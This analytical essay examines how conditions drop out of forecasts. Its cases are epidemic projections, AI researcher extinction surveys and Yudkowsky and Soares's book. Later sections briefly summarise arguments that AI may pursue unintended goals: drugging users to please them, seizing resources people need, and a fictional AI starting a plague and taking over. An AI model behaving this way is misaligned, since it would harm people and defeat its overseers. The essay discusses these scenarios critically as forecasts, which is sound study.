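On 25 March MPs on the Science and Technology Committee asked Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, how many people he expected to die. According to the transcript, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020), he answered that deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000 "with effectively a lockdown", and attributed the figure to the report of 16 March. Several of the report's suppression results are below 20,000, but others are far above it.

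The next day Deborah Birx, a member of the White House coronavirus task force, told reporters that the British researchers had "adjusted that number in the U.K. to 20,000", down from half a million. The Washington Examiner (2020) reported that she then discussed whether many people might have the virus without symptoms. She was looking to the virus for an explanation, but the two figures differed because they assumed different policies. National Review pointed out at the time that the paper had included the lower totals from the start.

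Ferguson replied on Twitter that his estimates of lethality had not changed and that, if anything, the virus looked slightly more transmissible than before. The figure of 20,000 deaths was conditional on the restrictions then in force, and without them he still expected up to about 500,000. The Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) reported this correction but left out the condition. It said that he stood by an estimate "which showed the coronavirus would kill 500,000 people" and that a "new model reading" had shrunk that estimate to 20,000.

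Two days later The Washington Times (2020) called the high figure "implausible and alarming", but it also quoted a science writer who listed the three conditions and their death tolls correctly. The fact-checkers at The Ferret later checked a circulating image that listed Ferguson's supposedly failed predictions, and explained that the 500,000 had not been a prediction of how many people would die. In June, Medical Xpress (2020) carried an Associated Press story that correctly described the 250,000 as a figure for a country with some social distancing. But the story called the higher figure "a worst-case scenario" instead of saying that it assumed no response, as reporters had done with Ebola.

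### Testing a forecast whose condition failed

Although nobody can observe Liberia without foreign aid or Britain without precautions, researchers can test the model behind each projection. They replace the assumption of no action with the measures people took, run the model again and compare the result with the recorded cases. If the two match, they have some reason to trust the model when they switch the measures off. The test is strict only if they change nothing else, because a match is much weaker evidence when they also adjust other values until the curve fits. Both kinds of check are unusual. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* that modellers rarely evaluate epidemic forecasts during or after the event.

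Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, reran the CDC model for Liberia. The original version had projected about 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October 2014 without further action, and the country reported 6,525. With 55% of patients in treatment units, care centres or similar settings from 23 September, the model gave 6,218. This is very close to the reported number because the researchers chose the 55% to make the model fit.

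They then moved all those patients back into homes without isolation. This added 9,097 cases, for a total of about 15,300. The original projection of 23,000 was about 50% higher, even though it had assumed that some patients would be isolated. Isolation after 23 September therefore accounts for only about 55% of the gap between the projection and the 6,525 reported cases. The rest must come from faults in the projection, changes in Liberia before that date, or both, and the exercise cannot separate them. It also cannot separate the effects of foreign aid from those of people's own caution, because the "similar settings" include safe burials and reduced contact with the sick.

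Frieden and Damon made a comparison that needed less adjustment, using the September projection for a Liberia that acted urgently from 24 September. It gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases by 21 January, against the 8,500 to 24,000 that they say occurred. The upper figures presumably allow for unreported cases, so comparing the lower ones is more informative. The agreement supports the model, though less strongly because they chose this scenario after seeing how the epidemic went. The allowance for unreported cases looks less secure. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) reduced the multiplier from 2.5 to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, given conditions at that time.

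Other teams' projections were also too high. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures. Eighteen of them overestimated the number of cases. These overestimates do not by themselves show that the models were faulty, since new measures did arrive. But the errors grew by 29% with each additional week of lead time, and they were 90% smaller in forecasts that included some slowing of growth, which is a crude way to allow for people's reactions. The WHO's projection, published the day before the CDC's, looked only six weeks ahead. It gave more than 20,000 cases by 2 November if control did not improve, and the count at the end of October was 13,567.

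For Covid-19, the lower figure is easier to test than the famous one because Britain met its main condition by locking down. Ferguson had thought deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, and commentators had welcomed that figure as a correction. By June, Britain had recorded more than 40,000 deaths.

Ferguson gave MPs two main reasons. The first was that his team had underestimated how far the epidemic had already spread. They had assumed that about two-thirds of infections arriving from abroad went undetected, when the true share was nearer 90%, according to Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*. The second was that about half the deaths occurred in care homes, which the team had assumed the government would shield from infection, as The London Economic reported. The 20,000 figure therefore also depended on care homes being shielded,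 a condition that Ferguson had not mentioned when he gave MPs the figure and that was not met.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested the model independently in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), using Imperial's code and the information available in March 2020. They found that it would have forecast the epidemic well if each infected person had initially infected about 3.5 others. Report 9 had used 2.4 and considered nothing above 2.6. This was a fault, but correcting it would raise the projected deaths without any response, if nothing else changed. In Report 9, those deaths rise from 410,000 to 550,000 as the number of onward infections goes from 2.0 to 2.6. The university's press office announced the study in *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19*, writing that it had verified that the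 original predictions "were accurate" but omitting the condition that each infected person initially infected about 3.5 others.

Models can also be right about something unexpected. In Report 9, adding school and university closures to the best mitigation package lowered the reduction in deaths from about 49% to about 30%. Closures slow the spread among young people, who then remain susceptible when the measures end, and later waves infect more old people. Rice and colleagues found the same effect. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a study of 74 countries, fitted a different model to the measures governments actually took, then simulated schools staying open. Its median estimate was that closures had raised British deaths by 7%. Because this effect is small and comes from another model, it supports the direction of Report 9's result more than its size.

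In all these exercises, it is hard to tell which measure slowed the epidemic. Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the death toll. An Edinburgh academic, commenting for the Science Media Centre (2020), replied that this estimate was not robust, because precautions people took before the lockdown may already have slowed the epidemic considerably.

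### Whether the no-action figure should come first

When modellers publish a frightening number that depends on a condition they think is unlikely, readers will remember the number and may trust the next warning less when it fails to come true. This is a fair criticism of the CDC's announcement and of many headlines, but it applies less well to the two papers. The CDC's modellers left the 1.4 million figure out of their abstract, and Ferguson and colleagues did not mention 510,000 in their summary, which warned instead that even a mitigated epidemic would probably kill hundreds of thousands.

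The modellers reply that a projection without action shows how much difference action would make. Meltzer told Scientific American that policy-makers needed to know what would happen "if we don't do something". He also gave a practical reason. He could add 100 treatment units to the model with two lines of code, but building them and making them work was much harder, and he could not predict how well it would go. A projection in which nothing changes at least has a clear meaning.

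That is a good reason to calculate the figure, but comparing outcomes with it measures the effect of everybody's reactions together. Even without a lockdown, people would change their behaviour as thousands died. Suppose, for illustration, that their own caution would have reduced British deaths from 510,000 to 400,000. A policy that kept deaths to 20,000 would then have saved 380,000 lives, but a comparison with no reaction at all would put the figure at 490,000. The mismatched climate comparisons had a similar defect, since the two worlds differed in more than policy. To measure the effect of a government's decision, modellers need a baseline in which the government does nothing and people still react. That baseline is harder to model, and a wrong guess about people's behaviour would affect every comparison made with it.

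The papers also contained figures that bore more directly on the decisions at hand. In September 2014 governments had already promised to act on Ebola, but it was unclear how quickly they would, and the CDC's model estimated that each month's delay would roughly triple daily cases at the peak. In March 2020 the British government was already planning to mitigate, so Mahase's BMJ news report *Covid-19* led with 260,000 potential deaths, the new model's estimate for that plan.

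## Surveys of AI researchers and the headline of a 5% or 10% chance of extinction

In a survey of experts, the conditions of a forecast are in the wording of each question, but news reports usually give only the answers. Two well-known answers about AI are that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction and that half of them put the chance at 10% or more. Both come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, carried out in 2022 and 2023. One question included the assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, but three others, which were more directly about extinction, did not.

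### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–2013

AI Impacts took the idea of assuming HLMI from earlier work. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, and 170 answered. The respondents had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or conferences on artificial general intelligence, belonged to the Greek AI association, or were among the 100 most cited authors in the field. The questionnaire defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

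In their last question about AI, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume "that such HLMI will at some point exist" and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13% to "on balance bad". The average for catastrophe was 24% among people from the conferences on general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 answers, but 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

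The condition changed in the paper's own abstract. It reports that experts expect superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, then that they see about a one in three chance that "this development" turns out badly. A reader would take that for the risk from superintelligence, but the question mentioned only HLMI. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, so the answers presumably also cover some futures in which it doesn't.

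Few respondents thought HLMI impossible. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which its probability would reach 50%, only 4% ticked "never", and 16.5% did so when the threshold was 90%. So for most respondents, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point excluded only a small part of what they thought could happen.

People who reject the idea altogether may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that even discussing imminent superintelligence was misguided, though in principle a doubter can accept an assumption for the sake of argument. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 nonrespondents and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who never replied disagreed with those who did.

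### The AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 and published it with academic colleagues as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey defines HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". HLMI is therefore a different condition in the two sets of results.

The group repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 participants, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. For that survey, the group invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and received 2,778 responses.

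Almost every respondent answered a question like Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, the worst being "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each 2023 respondent also saw one of three other questions, chosen at random. None of the three was conditional on HLMI. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the first. In table cells with two figures, the first is for 2022 and the second is for 2023.

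| Outcome | Told to assume HLMI? | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | Yes | 559; 2,704 | 5%; 5% | 14%; 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | No | 149; 1,321 | 5%; 5% | 15.7%; 16.2% | 41–50% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | No | 162; 661 | 10%; 10% | 20.5%; 19.4% | 51% |
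| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | No | 655 (2023 only) | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

The paper gives the shares for the last three questions as a range, from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, because its median answer was 10%, which means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more.

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues combine all four questions into one range, reporting that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk of something as bad as extinction. The abstract doesn't mention that the lower figure assumes HLMI and the upper one doesn't. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the range and carefully describes the outcome as "as serious as human extinction", but no reader could have recovered the missing assumption from the abstract alone.

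### What the wording changed

In 2023 the mean was 9% with the HLMI assumption and 16.2% without it. AI is presumably more likely to cause a catastrophe if HLMI exists than if it doesn't, so P(D|C) should be higher than P(D). The lower mean with the assumption suggests that the assumption wasn't the main difference between the questions.

The form of the question may explain this, because respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, unlike those who fill in a single blank for extinction. The description of the outcome probably doesn't explain it, because "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Whatever the cause, it affected the averages more than the assumption did.

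Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one of the questions. In 2022 each question got only about 150 answers, and the difference between the means could easily have been chance. In 2023 the means still differed by 3.2 points, and with the number of answers that year, a gap so large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

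Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as conditional and estimated the chance of disaster if people prove unable to control AI. The medians exaggerate the effect because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few more respondents choosing 10% can double the median. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was slightly above half for the question about control and somewhat below half for the other two.

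AI Impacts announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which called the higher figure "weirdly more" than the lower one. Both questions had asked about extinction or disempowerment, but the post described the 10% as the chance of "x-risk", short for existential risk, and the 5% as the chance of "human extinction". AI Impacts had written the questions itself, yet its shortened description of the 5% question hid the inconsistency. One reader commented that, before checking the questions, they had not found the gap surprising, because existential risk is the broader category.

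### "Half of AI researchers"

The 10% figure reached a wide audience in March 2023. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. They said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because of our inability to control AI. That month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also wrote in a New York Times essay that over 700 researchers had taken the survey and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems.

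The talk left out disempowerment but did give the cause, inability to control AI. The essay included disempowerment without the cause, so the outcome it described is closer to that of the other 2022 question, which had a median of 5%. Neither mentioned that only 162 people had answered the question about control, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people.

The small sample is the least serious of these faults, though critics made much of it. AI Impacts chose the 162 people at random from those taking the survey, so they should represent the other respondents reasonably well. Chance could have moved the share by about eight percentage points either way. When AI Impacts asked the question again in 2023, 661 people answered and 51% of them gave a probability of 10% or more, so the claim held up on that question.

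Some people instead based the claim on the question about long-run impact, in which 48% of respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. That version omits the HLMI assumption. It was also soon out of date, because the share fell to 38% in 2023. The new respondents from the four added venues do not seem to explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample.

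### "A 5% chance"

In January 2024, New Scientist covered the new survey under a headline that gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, according to scientists. Three of the four questions had a median of 5%. If the headline figure came from either of the extinction questions with that median, the headline didn't omit an assumption about HLMI, because neither question included one.

Headlines about a 5% or 10% chance of extinction leave out part of the question. Respondents were asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could include a future in which billions of people live on under machines they can't overrule. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on common criticisms that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents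 had written in comments that they had other disasters in mind. If a fifth of a respondent's 5% is for extinction, for example, their estimate for extinction is 1%. Respondents in this series have never been asked for the two probabilities separately, so nobody can properly work out the chance of extinction alone from their answers.

The paper's own heading for its section on these questions, "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", also leaves out disempowerment. Later writers have done the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean from the third extinction question as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which keeps the date but leaves out disempowerment, though it notes soon afterwards that people define "doom" differently.

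A headline that attributes 5% to "scientists" also suggests that they agree. On the question about long-run impact, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% to extremely bad outcomes, while one in ten gave at least 25%. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the median more accurately, writing that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5% or more. It also mentioned disempowerment and objected to how the question was framed.

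### How much the assumption matters

For the question that did assume HLMI, the effect of dropping the assumption depends on the period the reader has in mind. Suppose a respondent gives the median answer, a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists at some point. If she is 95% sure that it will exist, and counts only disasters that HLMI causes, her unconditional forecast is 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%, which a headline could reasonably round to 5%.

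The 5% figure would badly mislead a reader who took it as a forecast for the next ten years. The 2023 respondents together gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 22% by 2033, ten years after the survey. Multiplying that by 5% gives a chance of about 1.1% that HLMI arrives by 2033 and eventually turns out extremely badly. The chance that the disaster itself happens by 2033 is lower still, since the question was about the long run. This calculation is rough because it combines a group forecast with a median answer and assumes that HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. An early arrival might well be more dangerous, because people would have less time to prepare.

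The estimated date also depends on the wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The forecast for occupations reached 10% only in 2037, so using it would make the result for 2033 less than half a per cent.

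The 2047 date is also conditional. The survey asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and collapses that might delay HLMI. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts of AGI for RAND, summarise the result as a 50% probability of HLMI by 2047 and leave the condition out. Someone who multiplies that 50% by the 5% to correct for the condition that HLMI exists is still ignoring the condition that science continues without major disruption.

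AI has since advanced faster than these respondents expected, so the calculation today should use a higher probability that HLMI arrives within ten years. That higher probability makes dropping the assumption less misleading.

The third extinction question set a limit of 100 years, which lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents apparently expected most of the danger to come within a century, but none of the questions specified a decade.

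### Later surveys and altered questions

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and a year later its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". Other researchers have asked different questions, and their results are easy to confuse with those from the AI Impacts surveys.

Even small changes to a question make survey results hard to compare. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, and reworded many of the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% for an extinction-level outcome from HLMI. The median in both AI Impacts surveys was 5%. Either the new wording or the different sample could explain the lower figure.

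*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. The survey added a condition to the first extinction question by inserting the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. The paper lists the added word among several possible reasons for the difference, along with two years of AI progress between the surveys and the fact that people chose to attend an event about the danger. The comparison doesn't show how much the word contributed. But it does remove the need to guess whether governments or companies will try to prevent a disaster, which the original question doesn't specify.

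A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what worries them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the answers suggest that most are not concerned about an existential threat, since only about 3% put it first. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending human control of the world and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

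*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference can't be used to update the 5% figure, because it also depends on how much risk each researcher would accept for the sake of the benefits. One might want to slow down because of a 1% risk, while another might accept a 20% risk.

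### The people who did not answer

The 2023 survey received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. If the other 85% hold different views, the medians could be badly wrong despite the large sample. The usual suspicion is that people who worry about AI were more willing to take part.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, so most people did not know the survey would ask about extinction. It adds that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Even if everyone who left or skipped the later extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

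The survey's best evidence that enthusiasts for the subject aren't responsible for the result comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is weaker evidence against the opposite problem, that people who think the subject ridiculous stayed away, as Dreyfus did. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

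Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. A perfectly representative sample might therefore have produced a higher or lower figure, but these known differences are too small to account for the whole 5%.

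### Whether respondents hold a probability at all

A deeper objection, which would apply even if everyone had answered, is that respondents may have made up their probabilities on the spot. Many AI researchers have never considered human extinction as a possible result of their work and are suspicious of abstract arguments about things nobody has observed, but they will still give a probability if a survey asks for one. On this view, it is a mistake to infer that half the field believes in a 10% risk and then wonder why the field is so calm. The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents for their "current best guesses", which need not be settled beliefs.

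The results partly support the objection. AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and the answer was 17 years. It gave other respondents fixed dates and asked for probabilities, and their answers implied 34 years. A firm opinion about the date should not shift by 17 years because of the form of the question. In another study, which Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates gave probabilities of AI catastrophe nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

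AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, this last result has been found only once, and that its respondents probably did not write 5% when they meant something tiny. Anyone who wanted to enter a whole number for a negligible risk would have chosen 0% or 1%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express one in a million. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, whereas their answers should have been lower if the high numbers came from a lack of thought.

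These are good reasons to think that respondents meant "unlikely, but not negligible", but weaker reasons to think they meant 5% rather than 2% or 10%. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This may be because the field holds a steady opinion, or because people tend to pick 5% when they consider something unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

Grace thinks the forecasts are valuable mainly because they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and rough guesses are enough to do that. She also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, since deciding to rush or regulate a technology involves a judgment about how dangerous it is. But she doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and she recommends treating them as rough estimates and responding with closer study of the risks instead of acting on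 the exact figures.

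## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": a forecast about current methods

The survey questions did not specify how developers would build the AI that respondents had to imagine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes a forecast about superintelligence built with roughly the methods and knowledge developers have now, though its title omits this condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that tries to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and Nate Soares is its president. Some reviewers treated the book's forecast as one about superintelligence of any kind, or about AI research in general.

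### The thesis

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the website Lawfare, quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with an understanding of AI remotely like today's. Let B mean that somebody builds superintelligence, M that they do it with methods and understanding like the present ones, and D that everyone dies. The thesis is that P(D|B and M) is close to 1. It gives no probability for B or M.

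Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim complete certainty. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), a defence of the book on the forum LessWrong, quotes their online supplement, which compares the title to shouting "You'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison. In their view, that is the right thing to shout even though a brilliant doctor might save him. In the comments, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, said the book implied a probability above 98%. He thought nobody could justify such confidence on so complex a question, but called a probability above 20% "highly defensible".

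### Why the method matters

MIRI's *The Problem*, an online statement of the same case, gives more detail. It argues that an AI that can carry out long and difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently, and that developers will fail to give it the goals they intend. It also argues that if the AI is far more capable than people, it will take resources they need to survive, and they won't be able to stop it. The first and last of these claims would apply to superintelligence however people built it, but the claim that developers will fail depends mainly on their methods.

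AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes those methods. Developers start with billions of random numbers, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. An automatic process adjusts each number slightly according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. The resulting system works, but the developers can't read its goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call today's AIs "grown, not crafted".

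Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. Those goals might lead to very different behaviour once the AI had more power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness by favouring those who sought out energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. In the same way, an AI that learned to please its users might, given the chance, find that drugging them worked better than helping them.

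If developers could choose an AI's goals and check that it had them, this part of the argument would fail. MIRI expects such methods are possible in principle, but calls them a "long-term hope" that could take several generations of researchers to fulfil. It also doubts that the field could recognise a correct solution if someone proposed one, so its pessimism is partly about the researchers.

### The condition on policy

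In *The Problem*, MIRI also reports that its research leaders put the probability of extinction at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". Unlike the book's forecast, this one assumes that governments do little, but not that anyone builds superintelligence, so it already includes the leaders' view of how likely companies are to build it. If superintelligence is the only cause of extinction they have in mind, they must think it at least 90% likely that somebody will build it unless governments step in.

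Later in the text, MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. As a first step, it proposes that governments create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut that work down. MIRI published the 90% figure to help avert the catastrophe, and a reader who quotes it as MIRI's prediction leaves that out.

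That section of *The Problem* opens with the sentence "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The sentence doesn't mention methods, but a few sentences later MIRI restores the condition by referring to "a technical backdrop that's at all like the current one".

### What the title leaves out

The book's title keeps the condition that somebody builds superintelligence but drops the condition that they use current methods. The full thesis suggests that people could survive by not building it or by finding better methods first. The title suggests only the first option, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend because they think the second will take too long.

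In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move back and forth between a claim about superintelligence built with current methods and the same claim without that condition. He is sympathetic to the first claim and rejects the second. He points out that getting from the first to the second requires a further premise, and considers two: that superintelligence will arrive in a world very like today's, or that the world will be different by then but the differences won't help. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the latter premise, since they don't claim to know when superintelligence will come, and that they hardly argue for it in the book.

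As with the engineer's dam, dropping a condition does little harm if it is almost certain to hold or makes little difference to the outcome. Shlegeris's two premises correspond to these two cases. Otherwise, the claim can have very different probabilities with and without the condition. Suppose a reader accepts 98% for present methods but gives only 20% for the methods she expects in the future, and thinks developers are equally likely to use either. Her figure for "if anyone builds it" is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 59%. She can therefore agree with the book's thesis about present methods while disagreeing with its title, which omits that condition.

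The title simplifies the outcome as well. In a comment on Raemon's post, Soares wrote that he would use the word "death" with a general audience for some futures in which the AI keeps creatures that are to humans what dogs are to wolves. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, tentatively gave a 30% chance that every human dies if AI takes over, though he expected a takeover to kill most people.

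### What reviewers and reporters kept

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says the book claims that everyone will die "if tech companies succeed at their current plans". This wording keeps the condition that somebody builds superintelligence and at least hints at the method. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast page for *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* uses the phrase "If we keep going down the path we're on". The abstract of Yudkowsky and Soares shows that the book's publicity text also puts "on our current path" before the title.

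"Current path" is ambiguous, like "business as usual". It can mean that developers keep using today's methods, or that AI research continues as normal, with methods changing all the time. Greenblatt expects that AIs short of superintelligence will do a huge amount of research before anyone builds superintelligence, and that developers will therefore probably have stopped using current methods by then. Someone who agrees with him can accept that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, but reject that forecast for the current path in the second sense.

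Other retellings dropped the method entirely. The caption to an NPR photograph of Soares on Michigan Public's website (2025) says that time is running out "to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity", which at least implies that people can stop it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* leaves out every condition. It says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines "will inevitably kill everyone".

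The first "inevitably" has some basis in the book. Kraus quotes the authors as writing that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". But they also propose an international treaty to prevent it, so they can't think it will arrive whatever governments do. The second "inevitably" is further from the thesis, since it covers machines that people might build by methods nobody has invented yet.

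### What the authors expect to happen

Headlines that call the two men doomsayers who think AI will kill everyone are nevertheless fairly accurate. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, nominally as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity would not solve the problem "or even try very hard". According to Kraus, Yudkowsky also told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Soares doesn't save for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told The Atlantic in 2025 (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, reposted by the forum user Celerity, 2025).

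These forecasts are unconditional, or close to it. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky has since insisted that his 2022 post was about improving the odds and never tried to give an absolute number. He could have meant that and still been very pessimistic, since in the same post he called survival "unattainable".

These forecasts rest on both the book's thesis and a judgement about politics and institutions, namely that companies will press on with methods like today's and governments won't stop them in time. MIRI makes this judgement on its website, where it describes the alignment problem (how to give AI the intended goals) as "not on track to be solved before the leading companies succeed". Lists of experts' p(doom) that give Yudkowsky a single figure combine this judgement with the book's technical thesis.

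A reader can accept either judgement and reject the other. The table uses invented numbers for three people and covers only extinction caused by superintelligence built with current methods.

| View | P(D given B and M) | P(B and M) | Chance that both conditions hold and everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the thesis, expects nobody to stop the companies | 0.98 | 0.95 | 93% |
| Accepts the thesis, expects governments to ban superintelligence | 0.98 | 0.10 | 10% |
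| Rejects the thesis, expects nobody to stop the companies | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |

The people in the last two rows have similar overall forecasts but should want very different policies. The one who accepts the thesis bases nearly all of her optimism on the ban, so she has strong reason to campaign for it. The one who rejects it might think a ban sacrifices a lot to remove a small risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also less firm in their pessimism about politics than in their technical claim. According to AI Frontiers, the last part of the book cites the Cold War and the ozone layer as dangers that people dealt with, and they chose the "if" in the title deliberately. The 2022 post would be an odd basis for a campaign, but the book makes sense as an attempt to prove their own unconditional forecast wrong.

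Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate how much the world would react. In the book's fictional story, an AI named Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. He finds this implausible, and expects that job losses, scams and attacks involving AI would alarm the public long before superintelligence arrived. This objection concerns how likely the conditions are to hold. It doesn't challenge the thesis, which assumes that somebody builds superintelligence.

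### Whether anyone can test the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the thesis itself in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they run an AI company, Mechanize, and, as they note at the start, critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They ask for falsifiable predictions about weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. In their view, a theory about today's training methods is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. The epidemic models, by contrast, made predictions that researchers could compare with recorded cases and deaths.

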